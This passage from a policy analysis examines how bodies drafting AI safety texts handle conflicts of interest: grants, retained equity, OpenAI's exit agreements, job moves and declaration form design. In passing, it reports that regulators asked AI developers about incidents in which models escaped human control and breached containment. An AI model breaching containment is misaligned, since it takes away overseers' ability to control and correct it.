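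The EU's ban on contracts with AI providers may not cover the Microsoft grant, because companies usually make such agreements with the university rather than the professor. The form does cover it, since it includes support for the professor's research entity. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) thought declarations would not be enough. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argued that AI providers had spent years establishing think tanks and capturing academia, and that the Commission could not actively manage the resulting conflicts. It also warned that companies could challenge the Commission's decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial.

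The Council has a point about the scale of industry funding, but applying its argument would leave few university departments from which to recruit. The argument would also apply to foundations if a large funder with shares in one developer paid for much of the field. The Commission can deal with both kinds of funding by checking whether the funder gains from the specific decision, how much of the employer's budget it provides, and whether the grant is due for renewal while the expert is working on the text.

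Governments also have interests in these texts. The UK commissioned the Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on controlling advanced AI. The project awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for work led by Bengio, who also sits on the project's expert advisory board. The money goes to LawZero, not to him personally. According to Kahl, a minister told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants. The minister was also asked what interests board members declared and how they handled recusals, but did not address either.

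Bengio was still Chair of the Safety Report when the UK announced the grant. The UK would have little to gain from most of the report, but it could benefit from a flattering passage on the AI Security Institute's research. The EU's form would require Bengio to declare the grant, just as it would require him to declare one from Tallinn. Disclosing the grant in the Safety Report would have been enough for most chapters, and someone else could have had the final say on passages about the Institute.

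The UK checked for conflicts of interest before it awarded Mila the contract for the 2026 edition, as its procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked to see the assessment or a summary of it, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed. The assessment may have been thorough, but it concerned the contract, and nothing public shows whether it also covered the grants that funded the report's writers.

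Tucker and colleagues suggest funding the UN Panel from pooled contributions, so that no single government's money supports a particular piece of work. A pool could help with foundations too, if enough donors joined and none could withdraw its share over one unwelcome finding. It would help less when drafters' employers still depend on separate grants. For example, METR lists the AI Security Institute among its supporters, so a METR researcher who reviewed a passage on the Institute's tests would have a tie to declare regardless of how the text was funded.

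## Judging past work at AI companies

Unlike a grant, which supports a researcher during the work, a job at an AI developer may have ended years before a drafter starts. The drafter may still own shares in the company (retained equity), owe it contractual duties, feel loyal to or angry with it, or hope to go back.

| What may remain | How to treat it | What a biography reveals | What a declaration can reveal |
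|---|---|---|---|
| Retained equity | Conflict of interest, if the text could affect the company's value | Nothing | The company and, if the form asks, the amount |
| A contractual duty, such as a promise not to criticise | At least a potential conflict | Nothing | The duty, if the contract lets the person mention it |
| Loyalty or grievance | Bias | The former employer, and perhaps public criticism of it | Little more |
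| Prospect of returning | Potential conflict, once there is an application or offer | Nothing | The application or offer |

The European Commission named DeepMind in its biography of Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of the Code's working group on risk assessment. He had worked there on simulations for AI research before helping to build the UK AI Safety Institute's technical team. The biography does not give the date he left or mention whether he received or kept shares in DeepMind's owner, Google. Nothing suggests that he did. Nuria Oliver's biography, on the same list, refers to 25 years of research in "academia, industry, and NGOs" but does not name a company. The AI Office also had both people's CVs and declarations, but a member of the public checking for shares would not know which companies to ask Oliver about.

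### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that could restrict what they said for the rest of their lives. In one letter, OpenAI (2024) told an employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. The release required the employee to keep its terms secret forever, protect the company's confidential information, and avoid disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". If the employee broke these terms, OpenAI could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees.

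A drafter who had signed this contract could have put their own shares at risk by criticising OpenAI's safety testing. Readers would not have known, because disclosing the contract would also have broken it.

The contract did allow disclosures required by law, so it matters whether a declaration form has a legal basis. An EU regulation obliges members of the EU Scientific Panel to declare their interests, so a member could probably have mentioned the contract on the form. A writer of the Safety Report probably could not, because the report's procedures contain only a general principle about contributors' interests.

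The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped the clause from new exit contracts.

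Some people doubted that the release had reached everyone. An online post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and counted only five who had publicly confirmed their release. It invited former staff to announce that they were free to speak, which would make the silence of the others more informative. But one former employee commented that silence could mislead, because OpenAI had freed them to criticise it but not to reveal that the agreement had existed. They had to ask permission to say they were free. Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story for Vox, replied that she was confident OpenAI had released most people, and that about half a dozen former employees had told her so.

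Former staff also disagreed about how much the clause had mattered. One argued that people in policy jobs rarely criticise individual companies anyway, because they want to look impartial. That argument is weaker for someone who writes the Safety Report, which has to describe how well companies' safeguards work. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, had signed the agreement and thought it had probably had some effect on her. But she thought confidentiality agreements and companies' informal power over researchers did more to discourage criticism. When OpenAI released former staff from the clause, it left their duty of confidentiality in place.

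### Former OpenAI staff on the EU Scientific Panel

At least three of the 60 experts on the European Commission's list once worked at OpenAI: Miles Brundage, Jacob Hilton and Charlotte Stix. Their old jobs became relevant in autumn 2026, when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which people had lost control of models. The AI Act scientific panel contributed questions to both requests, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The announcement does not record which members wrote the questions or whether any recused themselves.

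The European Commission's declaration form required applicants to list, with dates, every job in the past five years at an organisation with an interest in the panel's field. They also had to list current investments in any one such company that were worth more than €10,000 or carried at least 5 per cent of the votes. They did not have to state the value, so €11,000 and €11 million of OpenAI shares could produce the same entry. The form does not mention share options or exit agreements. An applicant who had promised not to criticise OpenAI would have to report the promise under the last question, which covers anything else that could seem to undermine their independence.

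Brundage's declaration should include OpenAI. He led policy research there for seven years, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so he must have left within the five-year period. He now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside safety audits of the most advanced models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. AVERI has raised US$7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Those donors may own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited, so a reviewer should examine his current job as carefully as his work at OpenAI.

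One commenter on the *Canaries* post, evidently Hilton, disclosed that he had "a financial interest in the company" and that one of the exit agreements had applied to him until recently. Another participant calls him Jacob, and he makes an argument about the contract that the post credits to Hilton. He called OpenAI's widespread use of these agreements "highly inappropriate" and wrote that people should disclose a financial interest in the company where appropriate, or in some cases give it up.

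Hilton wrote this about two years before he joined the panel, and he may have sold or donated his stake since. Readers can check his entry under financial interests in the declarations PDF on the Commission's website. A large stake in OpenAI, if he still has one, would matter for both of the AI Office's requests, because OpenAI could benefit from trouble at Anthropic.

The *Canaries* post named Stix, then head of governance at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, among former staff who might have signed, but it had no evidence that she had. If she did sign, OpenAI's release would normally have freed her from the promise not to criticise the company.

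The ban on contracts with AI providers can also affect former employees, because a confidentiality agreement is a contract and usually outlasts the job. The European Commission's call for applicants excluded anyone "in a contractual relationship with a provider". Read literally, that would rule out almost everyone who had ever worked at an AI developer. The Commission's regulation is narrower and bans only contracts that could affect a member's independence. The Commission appointed three former OpenAI employees, so it presumably regards ordinary confidentiality duties as harmless. But a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI should fall under the ban, because panel members vote on formal warnings about companies' models.

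### One engineer under three rules

A hypothetical engineer left an AI developer in June 2025. She kept €400,000 of its shares and promised never to criticise it. A year later, three bodies consider her for work that affects the company.

| | IPCC | WHO | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former job | No direct question | Must declare (four-year look-back) | Must declare (five-year look-back) |
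| Shares | Must declare | Must declare (over US$5,000) | Must declare (over €10,000) |
| Promise not to criticise | General last question only | General last question only | General last question only |
| Who sees the answers | IPCC reviewers | WHO staff; the public sees a summary | The public |
| Effect of the shares | She must resolve any conflict the Bureau finds | Partial or total exclusion | No automatic bar; the Commission can restrict her role |

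The IPCC's reviewers would learn about the shares but not necessarily the job, though they could find it on her CV. The EU's ban on employees would not apply to her because she has left, so the outcome would depend on how the Commission handled her shares. All three bodies could miss the promise, especially if she thought mentioning it would breach her contract.

If she had left in 2019 instead, she would not have to declare the job on either the WHO's form or the EU's. Both forms would still require her to declare the shares, which might have become far more valuable. The entry would look like an ordinary investment, and a reader might not realise that she had helped build the company's early models.

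A form can avoid this without asking for a complete career history. For the Science Council's *Wider Impacts Beyond Food Safety Risk Assessment* (2024), advisers to the UK's Food Standards Agency had to declare relevant interests from the past five years and consider whether anything older was relevant. Public officials sometimes disclose much older ties. The UK government's published interests for Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, include an entry from 2019 or later that lists a job at the drug company Roche that ended in 2002.

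The engineer could resolve the conflict by selling her shares, but former employees of private companies cannot always sell when they want to. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She would have sold earlier, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally. It also refused for years, until late 2025, to let people donate their equity, according to Field (2025) in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. A former employee who was willing to give up her shares could therefore still hold them when the drafting began, and the organisers would then have to rely on recusal or choose someone else.

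### Moving to a company afterwards

The Safety Report's procedures had no rule covering Pascale Fung's move to Meta after she advised on the 2025 edition, and the same gap exists for drafters. The AI Office's call for chairs of the Code did not mention later jobs, so any of the 13 could have joined an AI developer the day after publication without telling the Commission. A reader has to follow each person's career to find out whether any of them did.

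Members of the EU Scientific Panel must report even "upcoming activities" while they serve, but the ban on working for AI providers ends with their two-year term. A member whose term ended in June 2028 could start at OpenAI in July. The EU treaty's duty of professional secrecy would still bar them from sharing confidential information about OpenAI's competitors.

Such moves happen elsewhere in AI policy. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a "revolving door" through which former policymakers go on to advise or work for major AI companies. A drafter who hopes for such a job may avoid annoying the company while still working on the text. A declaration form cannot reveal a hope that the drafter has told nobody about, so the IPCC's rule on pending job applications is probably as far as a form can go.

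### Insiders, critics and waiting periods

The best argument for appointing former employees is that they know how companies build and test their models, including which parts of a published safety report to question. But OpenAI's release defined confidential information to include its policies, operational procedures and practices, so a drafter who had signed it could not freely describe an unpublished test. They could still suggest questions to ask. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for all instances in which models had breached containment, and for the changes the companies had made to their risk assessments. Someone who has worked on such assessments is well placed to notice omissions in the answers.

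Some former employees are also among the companies' sharpest critics. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his OpenAI equity, which made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. OpenAI's message in May 2024 implies that it had not cancelled the equity. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo accusing the company of "recklessly racing to be the first" to build human-level AI. In February 2026 Euronews (2026) reported two more departures. Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, warned of a world "in peril", and Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, expressed "deep reservations" about that company's strategy.

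Nobody could reasonably suspect Kokotajlo of being too lenient towards OpenAI, but a grievance is also a bias, and OpenAI could fairly object if he had the final say on a passage about its conduct. People who criticise a company may also have a financial interest in it. Hilton, for example, disclosed his interest in OpenAI in the same discussion in which he criticised its exit agreements.

The alternative is a waiting period, in which anyone who worked for an AI developer could not draft a text until, say, two years after leaving. This would give loyalties and grievances time to fade, and is easy to check because it depends only on a date. It would also make drafters less likely to judge decisions that they or their close colleagues had made. But after two years the engineer could still have all her shares, and a lifelong promise not to criticise would still apply. Drafters would also lack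 some of the most recent inside knowledge, in a field where companies change their methods quickly.

A waiting period makes the most sense for work on a single company. Someone who left OpenAI six months ago should not lead the EU Scientific Panel's work on an OpenAI model, even if they own no shares. The Commission can already prevent this by choosing another rapporteur. For a general chapter of the Safety Report, how recently the person left matters less than whether they have sold their shares and are free to criticise the company.

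ICCL took a much stricter view in its letter to the Commission about the panel. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who holds that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and "must be eliminated". ICCL suggested that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, it could consider experts with conflicts for the AI Act's advisory forum, where companies and civil society groups give their views. That would suit a former employee who cannot or will not sell a large stake in a company, since the Commission would still hear their advice without giving them a vote on warnings about that company.

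## Writing a declaration rule for the next AI text

Suppose a government wants a new report on frontier AI and has to write its conflict-of-interest rule before recruiting anyone. Nadia, a hypothetical researcher, then applies. She left Anthropic 18 months ago and still owns 2,000 of its shares, worth US$166,000 at the US$83 offer price in its flotation. She now works for a non-profit that gets 60 per cent of its budget from one foundation. A good rule would require her to declare her former job, her shares and her employer's funding to a reviewer, and would still allow the report to use her knowledge in some way.

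### Who fills in the form

The narrowest option is to cover only the people responsible for the content, which keeps the paperwork down. The IPCC also covers its elected leaders, review editors and technical support staff. The Austrian Panel on Climate Change (APCC), a national counterpart of the IPCC, copied much of the IPCC's policy, but APCC (2022) also requires declarations from contributing authors, whom the IPCC leaves out. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets standards for carbon credits, has one policy for its board, expert panel and secretariat employees. ICVCM's *Conflicts of Interest policy* (2024) also allows its governance committee to add anyone else. The WHO has a separate form for contractors and other non-staff workers.

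Wide coverage suits AI texts because people other than the authors have had a lot of influence over them. Contractors helped to summarise comments on the Code, and the Safety Report's secretariat coordinates the edits after governments comment. A sensible rule would require the form from anyone who can choose the writers, change the wording or decide which comments the writers see. A company's reviewer can do none of these, so printing the company's name is enough.

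For the 2026 Safety Report, this test would have covered the Chair, 33 writers and 14 secretariat staff, plus the senior advisers if they could change the text. Without the advisers, that is 48 forms, close to the 46 that the IPCC committee reviewed at one meeting in February 2026.

If the rule is too narrow, outsiders find a tie that nobody had asked about, as campaigners may have done with the Code's contractors. Making it too wide brings in hundreds of nearly blank forms, and the organisation stops reading them.

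### What the form asks

An organisation can ask experts whether they have a conflict of interest, or ask for the facts and judge for itself. The first option is quick and respects the expert's judgement. The InterAcademy Partnership plans to have panel members sign a simple statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. It rejects rigid standards because a tie that is unacceptable on one panel may be desirable on another. That is a good argument for deciding case by case, but a reviewer needs more facts to do so. An expert could honestly believe that her employer's grant does not affect her and sign the statement without mentioning it.

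The best evidence that a declaration rule should ask about financial ties separately comes from medicine. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of whether authors with ties to drug and device companies were more likely to favour those companies' products. The studies covered 106 clinical guidelines and 1,809 advisory committee reports, as well as opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Across all four types, documents whose authors had financial ties were 1.26 times as likely as others to be favourable (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). The estimate for guidelines alone was the same, but its interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so chance could explain it. The studies also cannot rule out that companies pay experts who already like their products. The reviewers were unsure whether non-financial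 interests have any effect.

These figures apply only loosely to AI. Researchers can count how many medical guidelines recommend a drug, but the Safety Report makes no recommendations to count. The Code is closer to a guideline because its requirements can be strict or lax, but there are too few such codes to compare. The medical evidence is a good reason to ask AI experts about their financial interests, though it does not show how much those interests influence them.

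A form for an AI text could ask for:

1. every past or present job or consultancy at an AI developer, with dates
2. shares, options and any other stake in an AI developer
3. any contract that still limits what the expert can say about a developer
4. the expert's current employer, and who pays for the time spent on the text
5. each funder that provides more than a tenth of the employer's budget, with its share, the grant's end date and any stake in a developer that the expert knows of
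6. free or privileged access to models, computing power or data
7. pending job applications and offers
8. the same interests of a partner or other close family
9. offices or campaigns in which the expert has defended a position on the subject

Answering the third question could put someone in breach of a confidentiality clause. The WHO requires experts who cannot disclose the details of an interest to report at least that a conflict may exist, and WHO staff can then exclude them from the work. A declaration form for drafters of an AI text could allow the same answer.

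Answers to the fifth question need to include figures, because a grant of US$600,000 is 60 per cent of a US$1 million budget but only 6 per cent of a US$10 million one. Experts can supply this kind of detail. The Guidelines International Network (GIN), an association of organisations that write medical guidelines, collects it. Its form for the researcher Holger Schünemann (GIN, 2025) lists research funding of C$3 million, US$120,000 and C$8.9 million and records that the money went to institutions.

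The last question is about bias. It records a person's public positions, which organisers need to know to balance a team. The InterAcademy Partnership leaves bias out of its signed statement as too subjective to judge, but organisers can record public positions without judging anyone's opinions. APCC's form starts with a similar question, on whether climate policy is one of the core tasks of the author's employer.

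Nine questions may seem a lot for someone who writes four pages, so it is better to keep them factual and accept short answers. APCC cut its form to six questions, partly by telling authors to answer "no" about anything insignificant, which saves time but brings back the problem of letting experts judge themselves.

### How far back, and how much money

Look-back periods range from none at the IPCC to five years for the EU Scientific Panel. GIN asks about the current year and the previous three, and the WHO asks about four years. A short period saves people from having to reconstruct old consulting work and reviewers from having to consider ties that no longer matter, but a long one identifies people who left a company recently enough to still have friends, shares or grievances there.

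A rule can set different look-back periods for different ties. Five years is enough for grants and consultancies. Jobs at AI developers should have no time limit, because the industry is so young that listing them will rarely take more than a line or two. OpenAI, for example, is only 11 years old. Experts should declare shares and contractual duties for as long as they hold them. If the period for past jobs is too short, the form may list a shareholding but omit the job that explains it.

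Minimum amounts save people from listing trivial sums, but they work badly for shares. At US$83 each, 60 Anthropic shares are worth US$4,980, just below the WHO's threshold of US$5,000. If the price rose by 0.5 per cent, the owner would have to declare them. Shares in unlisted companies are even harder to assess, because their current value may be unknown.

The simplest solution is to have drafters declare every stake in an AI developer, however small, and give its value in bands, such as below US$10,000, US$10,000 to US$100,000, US$100,000 to US$1 million, and above US$1 million. Nadia would tick the third band, whereas she would not have to give the value on the EU Scientific Panel's form. A minimum still makes sense for travel and speaking fees, and the WHO's US$1,000 minimum for non-monetary support is a reasonable model.

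### Who reads the forms

Somebody has to check the declarations, because people leave things out. Since 2013, US drug and device companies have had to report their payments to doctors in a public federal database, which researchers can compare with what guideline authors declare. In *Evaluating Industry Payments Among Dermatology Clinical Practice Guidelines Development Panels*, Checketts, Sims and Vassar (2017) looked up 49 US dermatology guideline authors. Forty had received at least one payment, and 22 of them had not disclosed their industry ties accurately. Some of the discrepancies may have been innocent, since companies make reporting errors and an author can forget a paid lunch or think it irrelevant.

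AI has no such database. We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that checks AI researchers' funding disclosures against payment records, and such a study would be hard to do without a register. A reviewer can look up many grants in funders' records, but ordinary employees' shares do not appear in any public source. If Nadia left her shares off the form, probably nobody would find out. A direct question about shares, with dismissal for a false answer, is therefore more important in AI than in medicine.

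Reviewers can still check declarations to some extent. The WHO tells staff to search the internet for controversies and to compare an expert's form with those the expert filed for earlier WHO meetings. The AI Office told applicants to the EU Scientific Panel that it would check public information about them. Since the same people work on several AI texts, organisers could also ask applicants for copies of the forms they gave to other bodies.

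The people who picked an expert can also review the expert's declaration, as at the IPCC and the WHO. They know the subject and can decide quickly, but they want to clear the person they chose. The InterAcademy Partnership relies on the academies that nominate candidates, since the academies know the candidates first-hand. It gives the academies a checklist but does not expect it back, so it has no record of what they considered. For AI texts, relying on nominators would often mean relying on governments, which have their own reasons to want a nominee accepted.

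Independent reviewers are slower and may not see why a particular tie matters. A panel of three could avoid this, with a specialist in conflicts of interest, someone who understands how AI companies pay their staff and someone from outside the field. None of them should work on the text. Poor review is hard to spot from outside, but a long run of "no conflict found" findings without reasons is a warning sign.

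### What happens after a "yes"

The mildest response is to disclose the tie and change nothing else. This is free and doesn't remove any drafters, but a well-known experiment suggests it can backfire.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars more closely, advised them. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested US$16.48 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested US$20.16, or US$24.16 when the estimators knew about this incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough. The researchers think disclosure made advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, and that advisers also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

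The same researchers found the effect again in new experiments in 2011, but others have not. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports an experiment in which a slight majority of advisers gave deceptive advice whether or not the other player knew about their interests.

The experiment is weak evidence that declarations make AI texts worse, because its students advised strangers about a jar of coins without the co-authors and reviewers who can object when a drafter exaggerates. It is much better evidence against relying on readers to correct for a tie after they learn of it, so organisers who find a serious conflict have to act on it themselves.

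An expert who is recused from one topic can still contribute to the others. Recusal has to cover documents as well as meetings, and the WHO withholds the relevant papers from a guideline group member who sits out part of the work. Recusal fails when the conflict affects most of the agenda, or when the expert leaves the room but keeps arguing by email. Selling shares ends the conflict they create, though companies often bar insiders from selling for several months after going public. Exclusion is the safest remedy, but it has the biggest drawback, because the group loses all of the expert's knowledge.

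Balance is the right remedy for bias, and organisers can achieve it with a quota. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested keeping everyone with direct ties to industry or government off the UN Panel's main expert committee. They would allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20, and give companies their own advisory council. This would let drafters use the companies' knowledge without giving company staff control of the drafting.

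But their definition of a tie covers current employees and well-paid consultants. It expressly allows former employees and does not mention shares, so Nadia could join the main committee and keep all 2,000 of her shares. It might also exclude professors at state universities, depending on who counts as a government employee. A bar on current employees is easy to enforce, but the rule still needs a question about shares.

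### What the public sees

An organisation can publish the declaration forms, a summary of them, only its conclusion, or nothing. The AI Office published only its conclusion for the Code. The European AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for independence, "including absence of financial interests". That is a stronger assurance than a list of names, but a reader cannot check it. The AI Office kept the same approach for its next code, on marking AI-generated content. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* reports that in 2025 the Office again told would-be chairs that their declarations "may be made public". By then, however, the Commission had made publication compulsory for the EU Scientific Panel.

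Publishing declarations can also change what experts do before they start. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them turned it down when they had to disclose it, apparently because they did not want to look biased. Applicants should therefore know from the call that their declarations will be public. Nadia could then sell her shares before applying, if she were free to. She could not change her old job, and publishing ties like that only informs readers.

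The most useful declarations record both the interest and how it was managed. The UK government has published one for Ian Hogarth as chair of the AI Safety Institute, since renamed, which hosts the Safety Report's secretariat. It lists his role at the investment firm Plural and his company directorships, and describes the measures he agreed with his department's top official to manage potential conflicts. The government could ask the same of the Safety Report's Chair and lead writers.

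The main objection to a declaration rule is privacy. Drafters can reduce this concern by declaring bands of value instead of exact amounts, and by describing a relative's interest without naming the relative. The organisation should also keep the forms long enough for people to consult them when judging the text later. The WHO keeps them for at least ten years.

### Who pays for the text

The organisation producing the text has interests too, and a rule for experts does not cover them. The WHO accepts no money from companies, directly or indirectly, for producing guidelines. An organisation producing an AI text could likewise refuse money from AI developers. It would need to define "indirectly", because money from a foundation with most of its wealth in Anthropic shares might count.

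The easiest rule is to print each donor's name, the amount given and any conditions attached in the text itself. A single government can then pay for everything, as the UK does for the Safety Report, and readers can take that into account. The UN Panel's report printed only the donors' names.

### Nadia under six rules

The table is based on the assumptions that the IPCC and the WHO would apply their usual rules to a text on AI and that the foundation has an interest in the subject.

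| Body and role | What she would declare | Who would see it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, lead author | Shares, employer and the funder's relevant interests; old job only under the general last question | Working Group Bureau and its staff | She sells the shares or recuses herself if the Bureau finds a conflict; if it remains unresolved, she is normally out |
| WHO, guideline group member | Old job, shares with their value, employer, grant | WHO staff; colleagues and readers get a summary | Partial or total exclusion; she could not be chair |
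| The Code, vice-chair | Shares; old job and grant if she counts them as direct or indirect interests | AI Office; the public only if the AI Office chooses | Rejection, on a strict reading |
| EU Scientific Panel, member | Old job, shares without their value, employer, grant without its amount | Commission, then the public | Probably appointment, with restrictions on work about Anthropic |
| Safety Report, writer | No form found | Readers see her employer's name | No procedure; the Chair decides whether to appoint her |
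| UN Panel, member | Whatever she considers a conflict, most clearly the shares | UN reviewers; the public sees a short biography | Under the UN's 2002 regulations, she sells the shares or withdraws from matters that affect them |

Her shares cause her the most trouble wherever a procedure exists. A WHO guideline might list "significant shareholding" next to the company's name. The EU's rule would disclose the company but not the size of her stake, and the UN's would probably disclose neither.

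None of these bodies specifically asks what proportion of her employer's budget the foundation provides. In its guidance, the WHO asks for the amount of a grant, but a reviewer would have to look up the non-profit's accounts to work out the 60 per cent. The proportion matters because her job may depend on the foundation for much longer than she keeps the shares.

The results also run against common sense. Nadia would face fewer questions as a Safety Report writer than as an adviser on the EU Scientific Panel, even though the Safety Report's writers decide what ministers read about AI risk.

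Under this rule, she would declare all her interests and could write about most subjects. Until she sold her Anthropic shares, she would not work on passages that could affect the company's value, including comparisons of developers' safeguards. If those passages made up most of her chapter, she could advise its writers instead. After she sold the shares, her old job and the grant would remain on her public form, and the organisers would make sure that her chapter's other authors did not depend on the same foundation for funding.

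### Remedies for the UN Panel and what they would cost

Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish comprehensive declarations for every member and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules. They also ask governments and the UN Secretariat to pool donations and to separate the Panel's scientific work from the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims.

Itemised declarations would take little time. If each of the 40 members spent two hours on a form and a reviewer spent three hours checking it, the total would be 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. The members have already attended more than 60 online meetings, so two more hours each would add little. The risk to privacy is more serious. The Panel has members from at least 37 countries, and in some of them a published list of assets or foreign funders could make a member a target for criminals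 or an unfriendly government. The committee could let a member at risk withhold an entry, as long as it disclosed that it had done so.

Some experts would refuse to serve, most likely founders and executives with large holdings, but the UN has enough candidates to lose a few. The WHO advises its staff to start with a large pool in case they have to exclude some. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that the UN panel's members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO. The EU filled all 60 seats on its panel even though it made publication of declarations compulsory. Neither figure shows how many of the best people stayed away, and a specialist in dangerous-capability tests is much harder to replace than an average applicant.

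A standing committee would do more than publication alone, because it could act on what members declare. The UN may already do part of this work, if Kahl is right that it reviewed candidates' declarations. A committee would make that review continuous, and members could report new ties to it while drafting a report. The IPCC's appeals can take months, which is too long for an annual report, so the committee should have to decide within, say, two weeks. It should not include the Panel's co-chairs, whose own interests matter most. It should also publish a yearly count of interests declared, recusals and sales.

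The researchers would also like the Panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. These records could reveal whether members step aside when they should, but people speak less freely on the record, and the WHO requires its experts to keep committee deliberations confidential. A list of recusals by topic would give outsiders most of what they need and inhibit discussion much less.

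Pooled funding has the weakest case of the main proposals. It would stop donors from earmarking money for particular work, but governments and foundations like to choose what they pay for and might give less. Negotiating a pool could take longer than producing the Panel's next report, and the pool would not help much if one donor supplied half of it. The UN could immediately publish the amounts and conditions of its four donors' contributions. If these were small and unconditional, a pool would add little.
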